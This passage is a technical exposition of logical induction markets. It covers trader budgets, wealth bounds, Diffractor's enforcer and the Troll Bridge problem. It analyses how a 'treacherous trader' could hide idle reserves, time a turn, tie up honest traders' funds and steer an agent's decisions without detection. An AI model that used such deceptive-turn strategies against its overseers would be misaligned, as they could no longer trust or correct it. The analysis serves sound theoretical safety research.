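No single budget would suit every trader. One sound strategy might have to risk 5 dollars before it pays, and another 5,000. TradingFirm therefore runs a separate copy of every trader with every budget and adds up their orders:

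$$\text{TradingFirm}_n = \sum_{k \ge 1}\ \sum_{b \ge 1}\ 2^{-k-b}\cdot \text{Budgeter}_n(b, S^k).$$

$S^k$ stands for the orders of the $k$th trader on the list, leaving out any before day $k$. Trader 50, for example, starts on day 50, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. The infinite range of budgets is also manageable, because budgets above some size don't limit a trader's orders, so all copies of the trader with those budgets place the same order.

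MarketMaker then finds prices for this combined order. If $\text{LIA}_n$ denotes the algorithm's prices on day $n$, then

$$\text{LIA}_n = \text{MarketMaker}_n\big(\text{TradingFirm}_n(\text{LIA}_{\le n-1}),\ \text{LIA}_{\le n-1}\big).$$

A proof by contradiction shows that no efficiently computable trader exploits these prices. Suppose that some trader, from the day it joins, could win without limit and never be down by more than 6 dollars. Budgeter would never interfere with the copy of this trader that has a 7-dollar budget. That copy's gains would grow without limit, even after being multiplied by a fixed weight, however small. All the other copies together can lose at most 2 dollars after weighting, so the firm's total gains would also grow without limit. But MarketMaker keeps that total below one dollar, so no such trader exists.

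The many budgets also affect how a trader can spend. Suppose a trader without profits orders four shares in unsettled sentences every day at 50 cents each, risking 2 dollars a day.

| Budget | Weight | Shares on day 1 | Shares on day 2 | Shares on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $2 | 1/4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| $3 | 1/8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| $4 | 1/16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $5 | 1/32 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
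| $6 | 1/64 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All budgets, weighted | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

The last row includes the budgets above 6 dollars, and the trader's place on the list multiplies every figure by a further $2^{-k}$. The program orders the same amount each day, but its effective order falls by three quarters from one day to the next as copies with small budgets drop out. A trader with 100 dollars of settled profit lasts longer, because each copy can spend that profit as well as its budget. It can lose 2 dollars a day for 50 days before any copy drops out.

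### The most a trader can own

At the firm's scale, a copy with budget $b$ can lose $2^{-k-b} \cdot b$ dollars. Adding this up over all budgets gives the starting stake of trader $k$:

$$2^{-k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{4} + \tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{4}{16} + \dots\right) = 2^{-k} \cdot 2 = 2^{1-k}.$$

Trader 1 starts with a dollar, trader 2 with 50 cents and trader 3 with 25. All the stakes together come to 2 dollars.

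The following derivation turns this sum and MarketMaker's limit into a bound on any trader's wealth. Let a trader's wealth in a plausible world be its starting stake plus its weighted gains or losses there, and let $F_i$ be the firm's order on day $i$. Then on any day $n$ and in any world plausible on that day,

$$\text{total wealth of all traders} = 2 + \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} F_i\Big) < 2 + 1 = 3.$$

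Budgeter keeps every trader's wealth at zero or above, so no single trader can own more than the traders' combined wealth, which is less than 3 dollars. Trader 10 starts with about a fifth of a cent, so it can multiply its wealth at most about 1,500 times.

These amounts are in weighted dollars, and a trader may win far more in its own unweighted dollars. If no copy of trader $k$ has dropped out and its program has a sure profit of $G$ dollars, its weighted spendable wealth is $2^{-k}(2 + G)$. This must also be less than 3, so trader 10's sure profit can never exceed about 3,070 dollars. Only trader 19 or later could have a sure profit of a million dollars.

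The same arithmetic shows that a trader can make a large fortune only by winning money from traders ahead of it on the list. From day $k$ onwards, MarketMaker's tolerances add up to $2^{-k} + 2^{-k-1} + \dots = 2^{1-k}$, which is exactly the starting stake of trader $k$. The traders who join after it also bring $2^{1-k}$ in total. Even if trader $k$ won all of this, it would only triple its money. Anything more must come from the earlier traders, who started with most of the money, and trader $k$ can win it only while they are making mistakes and still have money to lose.

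In a logical inductor, the traders' total wealth can shrink, whereas in the Kelly market money only moves between traders. If the traders together buy a false sentence at one dollar, MarketMaker takes the other side of the trade, and the money they spent leaves the market for good.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't specify the order of the list, though it determines how much money each trader starts with. A treacherous trader listed ten places ahead of its honest twin starts with 1,024 times as much money. In the Bayesian examples, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 was enough to hold the price of the truth at 0.01 on the day of the turn.

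Suppose the list is ordered by program length. There are about twice as many programs of each length as of the length before, so one extra bit roughly doubles a program's place number. This cuts its stake by much more than half. For example, trader 11 starts with about a tenth of a cent, while trader 22 starts with about a twenty-thousandth of a cent. In Solomonoff's mixture, an extra bit only halves a hypothesis's weight. Adding an instruction to turn treacherous on a certain day would therefore shrink a trader's stake by a much larger factor than it would shrink a hypothesis's weight, at least if no shorter program places the same orders.

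The proof would also work with weights that fall less steeply, even as gently as Solomonoff's, as long as every weight is positive and the starting stakes add up to a finite sum. A designer can therefore change the starting ratio between a treacherous trader and its honest twin without losing the guarantee that no trader can exploit the market.

### Waiting for settlement

The 3-dollar limit applies to the traders' total wealth in each world separately. Their spendable wealth often adds up to much less, because traders on opposite sides of a bet have different worst plausible worlds.

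*market logic i* gives an example of a bet that ties up all of the traders' money. Alice wants to put 70 cents into a share, and Bob wants to bet 30 cents against it. The market-maker sets the price at 70 cents. Alice buys one share with all her money. Bob sells one and receives 70 cents, which brings his cash to a dollar, but he must keep all of it in case the share turns out to be worth a dollar. Together they own a dollar whatever the outcome, but neither can spend any money on anything else until the bet settles or they reverse the trade.

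Accurate traders' wealth can therefore grow at very different speeds. Suppose a trader can always find true sentences priced at 60 cents, and each time it stakes half its spendable wealth on them. When the bets settle, it has the half it kept plus the other half divided by 0.6, so its money grows by a third. If every bet takes 10 days to settle, the trader completes 10 rounds in 100 days and multiplies its money by about 18. If a bet placed on day $n$ settles only on day $n^2$, a trader that starts on day 2 finishes its rounds on days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Those four rounds take almost 180 years and roughly triple its money.

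The trader can avoid the wait by selling, but only if other traders come to agree with it before the proof arrives. If they push the price up to 90 cents, it can sell, make 30 cents of the possible 40-cent profit, and use the money at once.

A treacherous trader needs its money free on the day of the turn. Shares that will eventually pay well are of little use that day if they are still worthless in some plausible world. The trader's program fixes the day in advance, so it can prepare by taking only bets that will settle in time, or by selling its holdings in the days before. This costs it some profit, since the bets that take longest to settle may also be the ones that other traders have priced worst.

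### Idle wealth

Once the trader's money is no longer tied up, it can wait without losing any, because Budgeter takes no fee from a trader that places no orders and the money keeps its value. In the Kelly market, by contrast, a trader can be sure of keeping its share of the money only if it bets at exactly the market's probabilities. Similarly, a treacherous hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture must predict as well as the mixture on every subject until it turns, or it loses weight.

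A treacherous trader in a logical inductor can earn its money on one kind of sentence and spend it on another. For example, it might earn money on sentences about prime numbers, stay out of the market for a thousand days, and then spend everything on a sentence about whether some computer program ever halts. If it has never traded on such sentences before, it has no record of mistakes on them.

A trader that waits may miss out on money that an honest twin would earn by continuing to bet. But the cap on total wealth limits how far the idle trader can fall behind. If it has 30 cents after weighting, it owns more than a tenth of all the money in the market, however long it waits. Its share can grow as other traders lose money to MarketMaker.

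Idle money also doesn't affect prices, so nobody can tell from them that a trader has a large reserve. In the earlier two-rule example, the price was 80 cents because the first trader's order responds three times as strongly to the price as the second's. If the second trader had a hundred times as much money as the first, the price would still be 80 cents until the second trader's program ordered more.

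An honest trader's savings also have no effect on prices while they are idle. An honest program that always bets a single share may own a fortune and still sell only one share when a price goes badly wrong. In the Kelly market, an honest trader's wealth guarantees a minimum price for the truth because the trader always bets all of it, but wealth alone gives no such guarantee in a logical inductor. If Alice had bet only 35 of her 70 cents against Bob's 30, the price would have been 54 cents, and it would have fallen to zero if she had bet nothing.

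## What a rich trader can do to a price

On the day of the turn, a treacherous trader starts spending its savings on a false sentence. How far the price rises depends on how much money other traders bet against the sentence. The model below simplifies this to one sentence, two sides, and traders that stake everything they can. Traders in a logical inductor follow whatever rules their programs contain, but the simple case shows how far a given fortune can move a price, and for how long.

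### Everything on one day

Let the treacherous trader have spendable wealth $T$, and let the honest traders together have $H$. At a price $p$, the treacherous trader can buy $T/p$ shares. An honest trader that sells a share receives $p$ but may have to pay out a dollar, so each sale ties up $1-p$ of its own money. The honest traders can therefore sell $H/(1-p)$ shares. MarketMaker, the part of the algorithm that sets prices, looks for the price at which the two orders cancel:

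$$\frac{T}{p} = \frac{H}{1-p}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p = \frac{T}{T+H}.$$

With $T = 3$ and $H = 1$, the price is 0.75. The treacherous trader buys 4 shares from the honest traders for 3 dollars. The honest traders add their own dollar and hold all 4 dollars to cover the 4 shares they sold. When the deductive process refutes the sentence, the shares become worthless, so the treacherous trader has lost its 3 dollars and the honest traders own all 4. Only the ratio of $T$ to $H$ affects the price, so the same calculation works in cents or fractions of a cent.

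Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, derives the same rule for markets in which people bet. His traders have limited budgets, care only about expected profit and ignore their own effect on the price, so each stakes their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. The price of "yes" then equals the fraction of the money staked on "yes". Manski credits a 1977 study with the same result for two-horse races.

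Such a price is weak evidence of how sure the bettors are. By Manski's bounds, a price of 0.75 is compatible with a money-weighted average belief anywhere from 0.56 to 0.94. Someone who sees only the price can't tell whether the buyers thought the sentence slightly too cheap at 75 cents or would have bought it at any price below a dollar.

To push the price of a false sentence to 0.50, a treacherous trader needs as much money as the honest traders stake against it. It needs 9 times as much to reach 0.90 and 99 times as much to reach 0.99. In the logical inductor's algorithm, all traders together own less than $3 after weighting. If honest traders stake $0.30 of that, the treacherous trader has less than $2.70, so the price stays below 0.90.

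The honest traders can sensibly stake everything only if they are certain. Suppose they give the sentence a 30 percent chance of being true. Selling it at 75 cents is still an excellent bet, but a trader that stakes all its money on ten such bets in a row has only a 3 percent chance of surviving them all, so a more careful trader holds some money back. If all the traders follow the Kelly rule, and the treacherous trader bets as though the sentence were certain to be true, the price, which is the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities, is 83 cents instead of 75. The honest traders' doubt therefore helps the treacherous trader, which can stake everything because it does not need to preserve its money.

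### Three days of spending

The treacherous trader could spend 1 dollar a day for three days instead of 3 dollars at once. The honest traders again start with 1 dollar and stake all their available money each day. The result depends on how long bets take to settle.

| | Settlement overnight | Settlement after two nights | Settlement after day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on day 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
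| Price on day 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Price on day 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Honest traders' final wealth | $4 | $3 | $2 |

With overnight settlement, the honest traders have 2 dollars on day 2 and 3 dollars on day 3, because they win the money the treacherous trader spent on distortion the day before. The price of the truth, which is one minus the price of the false sentence, is 0.50 on day 1, 0.67 on day 2 and 0.75 on day 3. The product of these prices is 0.25, the same as the price of the truth when the treacherous trader spent everything on one day. This again reflects the Kelly market's fixed budget for error. The honest traders start with a quarter of the money, and the treacherous trader can spread the damage over more days but cannot increase the total log loss.

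With slow settlement, that budget no longer limits the damage. After day 1, the honest traders hold 2 dollars in cash, but they would owe 2 dollars if the sentence were true, and it is still true in some plausible world. Under the budget rule, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) state it in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, a trader must be able to afford a trade in every world consistent with the proofs so far. The honest traders therefore can't sell more of the sentence, because they would lose money in the worlds where it is true, and in those worlds they have nothing left.

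So on day 2 nobody can sell to the treacherous trader, and MarketMaker raises the price to one dollar. With nobody selling, an order for one cent would have the same effect as the trader's second dollar, so a total of $1.02 would have produced all three prices in the last column. In the Kelly market, the error budget rules out a price of 1 for something false, because the log loss would be infinite.

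Traders with spare funds could prevent this, but only if they have enough to match the treacherous trader's order. If that order is for 1 dollar, another 10 cents from honest traders lowers the price only to 0.91. New traders join the market every day but bring very little money. The trader that joins on day 20 starts with about two millionths of a dollar.

The honest traders could also ration their money. If they stake a third of a dollar each day, the treacherous trader can hold the price at 0.75 for all three days. Without slow settlement, the same money would hold it there for only one. Rationing also helps a treacherous trader that needs to move the price on only one of the three days. It can save its 3 dollars for that day, when the honest traders stake only a third of a dollar, and push the price to 0.90.

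A treacherous trader can also deliberately tie up honest traders' money at little cost. Suppose it first buys a different false sentence, one that will take a long time to settle, until the price reaches 10 cents. Honest traders that stake everything on any profitable bet will put up their whole dollar to sell it, while the treacherous trader spends only 11 cents. The honest traders will make 11 percent when the bet settles, but until then they have no money left to correct any other price. This works only against traders that keep no reserve for better opportunities.

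Distorting a price for a long time grows more expensive if bets settle quickly, because the honest side gets richer every day. If bets settle slowly, the honest side runs out of money that isn't tied up in bets, and the treacherous trader can hold the price at little further cost until the first bets settle. The treacherous trader's best target is a sentence that the deductive process will never settle, or will settle only after somebody has acted on the price.

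### Distortion at no cost

In these examples, the treacherous trader loses everything it spends. But Garrabrant's rich trader, which starts with most of the wealth in the market, controls an agent's decision and loses nothing. The agent can take 5 dollars or 10, and it decides using the market's estimates of what each option would bring. The trader keeps the estimate for the 10 dollars low, so the agent takes the 5.

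The trader does this with conditional contracts, bets that count only if the agent takes a certain action. A trader can build one out of ordinary shares. Suppose a share in "the agent takes the 10" costs 20 cents, and a share in "the agent takes the 10 and gains nothing" costs 10 cents. The trader buys one share of the second kind and sells half a share of the first, each for 10 cents, so its net cost is zero. If the agent takes the 5, both shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes the 10, the trader makes 50 cents when the agent gains nothing and loses 50 cents otherwise.

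Since the agent takes the 5, the false bets are called off and the trader gets all its money back. It can then repeat the trick in the next round. The agent never finds out that the estimate was wrong, because it acts on the estimate.

Garrabrant considers a fix in which the agent explores, occasionally picking an action at random. The false bets then sometimes count, the trader loses money on them, and the agent comes to take the 10 dollars almost every time. In the comments, a reader suggested leaving the agent unchanged and instead funding other traders to bet that every action has at least a small probability. Sam Eisenstat replied that this would not make the rich trader lose money. The trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes those actions, whatever probability the market assigns them.

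### The enforcer

In *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), a researcher who writes as Diffractor uses a rich trader, called the enforcer, to keep an agent making a good decision. The enforcer is the closest construction in the literature to a trader that uses its wealth to hold a price in place.

Each day, the agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 1 or stay put for a payoff of 0.5. It normally chooses the option with the higher expected payoff under the market's conditional prices. On a small fraction of days, it explores by choosing at random. If it crosses while exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is 0.

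Crossing deliberately is safe, so the agent ought to cross. *Troll Bridge* presents a version of this problem and credits its results to Eisenstat. It describes an agent with a logical inductor that may cross successfully for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds a proof that crossing leads to disaster and stops. The enforcer's job is to keep the price of a successful crossing high enough that the agent never stops crossing.

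The enforcer buys conditional contracts on a successful crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. It buys more as the price falls, and by 50.5 cents it has staked everything it owns. Unless other traders exhaust its money, the price, and so the market's estimate for crossing, stays at or above 0.505. The estimate for staying put eventually settles within 0.005 of the true value, 0.5. The enforcer starts trading only after that happens, and from then on the estimate for crossing is always higher than the estimate for staying put.

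The other traders can overwhelm the enforcer only by selling it more contracts than it can buy. Under the post's own budget rule, a trader can move only as many shares in a day as it has dollars, so the enforcer is safe while it is richer than all the sellers combined. Diffractor calculates that the other traders together can never move more than 7 shares in a day, plus one for every dollar they have won from the enforcer. A designer can give the enforcer as much starting money as necessary.

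The sellers are also making a bad bet. Suppose 1 crossing in 100 happens during exploration. If they sell one contract on each of 100 crossings at 51 cents, they collect 51 dollars and pay out 99. The enforcer makes 48 dollars by holding the price where it wants it, so its lead should grow.

*Passing Troll Bridge* doesn't fully prove that this works. It makes several assumptions:

- The deductive process must not reveal explosions sooner than successes. If it did, the enforcer would have to pay for its losses at once while its winnings stayed tied up, and the sellers could ruin it even though its bets were good.
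- The market must remain completely uncertain about each day's payoff until the process reveals it. Diffractor calls this a simplification that shouldn't change much.
- The agent's exploration must behave like true randomness, although a program can produce only pseudorandom choices.

The proof also ignores the small errors in MarketMaker's prices, and it lacks one mathematical step. Diffractor needs to show that gamblers who keep making unfavourable bets against a much richer opponent will very probably never become as rich as that opponent. Diffractor is very confident that such a result exists but does not supply one.

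If the exploration is truly random, a standard inequality seems to fill this gap. Someone who makes only fair or unfavourable bets and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in $k$ chance of ever multiplying their money by $k$. If the enforcer starts with 1,400 dollars and the sellers with 7, the sellers would need about 700 to draw level. Their chance of ever making that hundredfold gain is at most about 1 percent. The pseudorandom case would still need a separate argument.

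Unlike a treacherous trader, the enforcer makes its bets come true by maintaining the price. The agent sees a high price, crosses deliberately, and arrives safely. A treacherous trader that held up the price of a false theorem in the same way would lose money on every share, since no price can make the theorem true.

But where a decision depends on the price, a treacherous trader could use the same mechanism. Suppose a rich trader bets that crossing will fail and pushes the price of success close to zero. The agent then crosses only when it explores, the troll blows up the bridge every time, and the trader wins its bets. Exploration ruined Garrabrant's rich trader, but here it makes money for the trader that keeps the agent from crossing. Either a high or a low price can sustain itself, and the side that starts with more money can determine which one does.

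### What a proof does to a fortune

While designing the enforcer, Diffractor found a loophole in the standard budget rule. The rule lets a trader with hardly any money buy as many shares of a proved sentence as its program can specify, because the purchase cannot lose money in any plausible world.

A trader's order can be enormous. *Passing Troll Bridge* notes that the largest number a trader can name grows double-exponentially with the day. For example, a program that starts with 2 and squares it ten times reaches a number with 309 digits. The algorithm gives very little weight to traders far down its list, but trader 50's weight shortens an order of that size by only about 15 digits, and the budget weights need not shorten it much more.

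A trader on the other side, who sells the proved sentence for less than a dollar, loses money in every plausible world, so the budget rule still limits its order. In the two-sided model, $T$ stays finite while $H$ can be made arbitrarily large, so the price of the falsehood falls to nearly zero. A rich trader can therefore distort the prices only of sentences that the deductive process has not yet settled.

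The same holds for sentences that follow from the published ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If the process has published "A or B" and later publishes "not A", then B is true in every plausible world, even if the process has never published B. Honest traders can then buy B without limit. *Market logic i* describes a simplified market and uses outside evidence only to model an arbitrarily wealthy trader that cancels any pressure on a price. In a logical inductor, any small trader that bets on a proof gains that kind of power.

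Most distortions can last only until a proof appears and some trader's program notices it and responds. Even if a treacherous trader has tied up all their money in slow bets, honest traders need almost none to correct the price once there is a proof.

A small trader can overcome the rich trader who, in Garrabrant's example, keeps an agent from taking 10 dollars. It is easy to prove that whoever takes the 10 dollars gets 10 dollars, and when the proof appears, the small trader can buy huge numbers of shares in that statement and overwhelm the rich one. A comment under Garrabrant's post points out that the agent would choose correctly if the market gave probability 1 to everything already proved. Diffractor strongly suspects that somebody who controlled the order in which proofs appear could steer the agent to either choice. If so, the deductive process would control the agent's decision instead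 of the richest trader.

In the bridge problem, the loophole works against the agent. Suppose the deductive process published a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. A small trader would bet an enormous amount on the explosion, the price of a successful crossing would collapse, and the agent would stop crossing deliberately. It would then cross only while exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge, so the proof's appearance would have made its conclusion true.

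This is enough to produce the proof, by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can also prove the statement. The deductive process would eventually publish that proof, and the enforcer's fortune would no longer protect the agent. Diffractor concludes only that, under the standard budget rule, the loophole "appears to allow" the agent to end up refusing to cross.

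### A cap on trade size

*Passing Troll Bridge* closes the loophole by limiting the size of a trade instead of its possible loss. Let $\text{shares}$ be the total number of shares in the trader's order, and let $\text{funds}(\mathbb{W})$ be the money it has in the plausible world $\mathbb{W}$. The new rule multiplies the order by

$$\min_{\mathbb{W}}\ \frac{1}{\max\big(1,\ \text{shares}\,/\,\text{funds}(\mathbb{W})\big)}.$$

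This rule limits the number of shares a trader can buy or sell, whereas the standard rule limits its possible loss. A trader with 10 dollars in its worst plausible world can trade at most 10 shares a day, even if the deductive process has proved the sentence it is buying. If a proof appeared that crossing the bridge leads to disaster, the small trader could place only a small bet on it, and the enforcer could keep the price up. The agent would go on crossing despite the proof, so a proof would no longer make its own conclusion true, and Löb's theorem would not apply.

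The cap also has a drawback. Consider a market that, on day $n$, prices a newly proved sentence at $1 - 1/n^2$, which is slightly too low. A trader that buys one share a day makes at most about $1.64 over all time. One that buys $n^2$ shares on day $n$ makes a riskless dollar every day, so it exploits the market. Under the standard rule, the budget would allow these purchases, and they would push the price up. Under the cap, a trader can buy at most one share for each dollar it has, so these purchases multiply its money by at most $1 + 1/n^2$ on day $n$, which is less than a factor of four over all time. The trader can't keep buying $n^2$ shares a day, so the modified algorithm does not rule out such an error.

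The modified market is not a logical inductor, because an efficiently computable trader can exploit it, but Diffractor argues that it keeps every good property that the original paper on logical induction proves. The cap still protects the market against any trader whose orders never exceed the trader's lowest possible wealth by more than a fixed amount. Nearly all the traders in the original proofs already stay within this limit, and Diffractor outlines how to adjust the others.

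In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Abram Demski calls this general way of crossing the bridge "worryingly unprincipled". It works only because the agent's beliefs follow logic somewhat loosely. Any trader that made them follow logic more closely would collect free money, and the beliefs would be better by every ordinary standard, but they would lead the agent to a much worse decision. Demski finds the approach interesting but would want a principled reason to leave the beliefs loose in this one case.

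The slack also helps a treacherous trader. Under the cap, a trader with 3 dollars can buy 3 shares of an unproved falsehood at any price, while honest traders with 1 dollar can sell only 1. No price balances these orders, so MarketMaker sets the price at 1 dollar, and the richer side has determined the price outright. Under the standard rule, it would only pull the price towards its own view, to 0.75 dollars.

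A treacherous trader could keep the price of a sentence wrong for days even after the sentence is proved. Suppose it has 100 dollars and holds the price near zero, while an honest trader starts with 1 dollar. The honest trader can buy only one share on the first day, but it gains almost a dollar on that share, so it can buy two the next day and four the day after. After six days it has about 64 dollars and the treacherous trader has about 37, so on the seventh day the honest trader can outbid it. Under the standard rule, the honest trader could have corrected the price on the first day.

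## What the logical induction criterion guarantees, and what it leaves open

On any one day, the side with more money available to bet can largely decide a price. The logical induction criterion applies to an infinite sequence of days. It guarantees that some kinds of treachery eventually end, however rich the treacherous traders are, but not that they end by any particular day.

### Why the prices of theorems must recover

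A fast program can write out a list of theorems, one for each day, whose proofs may be enormously long. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no single proof covers all inputs. The nth sentence on the list is "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". That sentence is quick to write, but proving it may require running the program until it finishes.

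Suppose treacherous traders push the price of the day's theorem below 90 cents on infinitely many days. An opponent can buy one share on such a day, then wait until the deductive process has settled the sentence. The share is then worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the opponent has gained at least 10 cents, and it can repeat the trade the next time a day's theorem is priced below 90 cents. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so it never risks more than a dollar, but its gains grow without limit. The criterion forbids this combination of bounded risk and unlimited gains, so the price can be below 90 cents on only finitely many days.

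The same argument works for a margin of 1 cent or any other fixed margin. If $\varphi_n$ is the nth theorem and $\mathbb{P}_n$ gives the prices on day $n$, then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) = 1.$$

Garrabrant and colleagues call this result provability induction. For a list of sentences that the axioms refute, the limit is 0.

The opponent must be a fast program, but checking whether a sentence has been settled may take a long time. In the full proof, the opponent runs each check for only n steps on day n and treats the sentence as unsettled until some check finishes. This delays its next purchase, but not forever. The opponent must also satisfy the continuity condition, so it buys a fraction of a share when the price is between 90 and 95 cents and a whole share only when the price is below 90.

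A treacherous trader can't evade opponents by choosing its targets in a complicated way. If its program uses only the date to pick a false sentence each day, that program is a fast way to list false sentences, so an opponent can include a copy of it and sell whatever it picks.

Waiting until a theorem's price is near a dollar before attacking it doesn't help either. A companion result, persistence of knowledge, guarantees that for any margin, there is a point on the list beyond which the nth theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar from day n onward.

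### Distortions that average out

A treacherous trader might prefer sentences whose truth nobody can predict, such as "the nth digit of pi is a 7". If the trader pushes the price from 10 cents to 20, an opponent that sells a share gains 20 cents nine times in ten and loses 80 cents otherwise, an average profit of 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 10 cents, provided no efficient rule, even one that looks at market prices, can pick out digits that are 7 more or less often than a tenth of the time.

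They also prove a more general result, which they call unbiasedness from feedback. Give each day $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, so that the weights add up to infinity. An efficient rule must produce the weights, but the rule may respond continuously to prices, so it can single out days on which some price jumped. Let $t_i$ be 1 if the axioms prove the day's sentence $\varphi_i$ and 0 if they refute it. Suppose also that the days with positive weight are far enough apart for a computer to work out each answer by about the time the next such day arrives. Then

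$$\frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,\big(\mathbb{P}_i(\varphi_i) - t_i\big)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} \;\longrightarrow\; 0 .$$

The freedom to choose weights makes this a strong result. Consider a trader that attacks only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, making the price 90 cents too high each time. Its 20 attacks in the first million days add only 0.000018 to the average error over that period. But an opponent can give the attack days a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, which makes the average error 0.9. The theorem rules that out in the long run if each answer is known before the next attack.

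Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, as when a price is 30 cents too high on half the days and 30 cents too low on the rest. If an efficient rule can distinguish the two kinds of day, the theorem applies to each kind separately. A treacherous trader that chooses the direction of the error has such a rule in its program.

If answers arrive too slowly, the guarantee is weaker. The average error must come close to zero infinitely often, but it may be large in between. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is all true or all false, depending on whether some very distant digit of pi is even, so a sensible reasoner prices every sentence at 50 cents. If a block of a billion then turns out to be true, nearly all the sentences so far are true, yet the reasoner gave them 50 percent. An auditor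 who had only the prices and the results could hardly tell this bad luck from a distortion.

### A turn that others can foresee

Other traders may know about a turn in advance, since a fast program can run a copy of the treacherous trader's program with tomorrow's date. Suppose a false sentence costs 5 cents on day 999, and a speculator can foresee that a rich trader will push it to 75 cents on day 1,000. The speculator can buy on day 999, sell the next day, and make 70 cents a share even though the sentence is false. Enough such buying would raise the price on day 999 towards 75 cents.

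Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about such cases, called no expected net update. Let $f(n)$ be some later day, chosen by a reasonably fast rule, and let $\mathbb{E}_n$ be an expected value calculated from the prices on day $n$. For any efficiently listable sequence of sentences,

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big] \;\longrightarrow\; 0 .$$

In the long run, today's price equals today's estimate of the later price. This would hold even if both prices were wrong. If the sentences can be proved or refuted, provability induction eventually makes both prices right, but before then, anticipating a later distortion could distort earlier prices too. Someone who had to act on day 999 would be better off if the market had not anticipated the turn.

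Foresight also helps the honest traders, because they can save money for the day of the turn. If the honest traders in the two-sided model had saved 3 dollars instead of 1, the price of the false sentence would have been 0.50 instead of 0.75. The criterion does not determine whether speculation or saving has the larger effect on a particular day.

A related theorem, self-trust, concerns what today's prices imply about later mistakes. Let $I_n$ be 1 if the later price $\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)$ is clearly above some threshold $p$ and 0 if it is not above $p$, with a smooth transition between the two. Let $X_n$ be 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise. Then, with an error that shrinks to zero,

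$$\mathbb{E}_n[X_n I_n] \;\ge\; p \cdot \mathbb{E}_n[I_n].$$

If $p$ is 0.9, then today's market gives the sentence a probability of at least 90 percent, conditional on the later price exceeding 90 cents. The market therefore gives a probability of at most 10 percent to the later price exceeding 90 cents and the sentence being false.

A designer therefore can't rely on the market to detect its own distortions. The designer could check the market's probability that a later price will be both high and wrong, but in the long run that probability will always be low. For theorems and refutable sentences, the low probability is eventually justified because large distortions stop, but it may not be justified when the designer checks.

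Self-trust leaves room for one kind of doubt. A sentence can be defined to be true exactly when its own price on day $f(n)$ is below 50 cents. If that price is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, and the market learns this. The smooth transition in $I_n$ keeps the theorem consistent with such cases because it does not sharply distinguish a price of exactly 50 cents from one extremely close to it.

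### No date for the last distortion

Garrabrant and colleagues compare their list of theorems to the results of Srinivasa Ramanujan, which he often stated without proof, and the market to G. H. Hardy, who checked them. Once Hardy has verified enough of the claims, he begins to trust Ramanujan even on claims he is far from being able to prove. A treacherous Ramanujan would state a million truths and then only falsehoods. Provability induction applies to the falsehoods too, so their prices must eventually approach zero. But the market may first accept many of them, especially if each takes years to refute.

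No program can calculate, for every sentence, when its price will become accurate. Suppose a program could take any sentence $\varphi$ and any margin $\varepsilon$, and name a day after which the price of $\varphi$ would always exceed $1 - \varepsilon$ if $\varphi$ were a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues show that we could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching the price. If $\varphi$ is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, the price converges to something below 1, so for some margin $\varepsilon$ the price will be at or below $1 - \varepsilon$ after the named day, which shows that $\varphi$ is not a theorem. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of a theory that can describe computations.

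This result holds for every logical inductor, whatever algorithm produces it. The proof does not depend on treacherous traders, so a market without any would have the same problem.

### One critical day

The criterion also permits arbitrary errors on any finite set of days. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be one if we set every price to zero on the 23rd day.

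The reason is easiest to see in their algorithm's markets, where only finitely many sentences have a nonzero price on any day. Suppose we change the prices on day 23, and some trader exploits the changed market. Another trader can copy its program, with the changed prices for day 23 written in as a table. The copy places no orders on day 23 and the same orders as the original trader on every other day. Their winnings differ by at most a fixed amount, so the copy exploits the original market, which means that market was not a logical inductor either.

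Suppose an engineer will consult the market on day 1,000 about whether a reactor is safe to switch on. The market can satisfy the criterion whatever the price is that day, and even if every price on the previous 999 days was wrong. An attack that needs only one false price at one moment is therefore compatible with the guarantee that no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Because of the same fact, a designer who distrusts the market's prices for the first million days can replace them with those of a more cautious method, and the result is still a logical inductor. But the designer has to find a better method without help from the criterion.

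A logical inductor recovers from such errors, even from assigning a price of zero to a true statement, whereas a Bayesian mixture can never raise a hypothesis's weight once it is zero.

### Why there is no fixed loss budget

The designer of a Bayesian mixture chooses its starting weights, so the limit on its excess log loss is a known number. The logical induction criterion alone can't provide such a number. If we changed any logical inductor's prices so that it gave something true a price of 1 cent on each of the first million days, its log loss on those days would be about 4.6 million. It would still be a logical inductor, even if the change covered a billion days.

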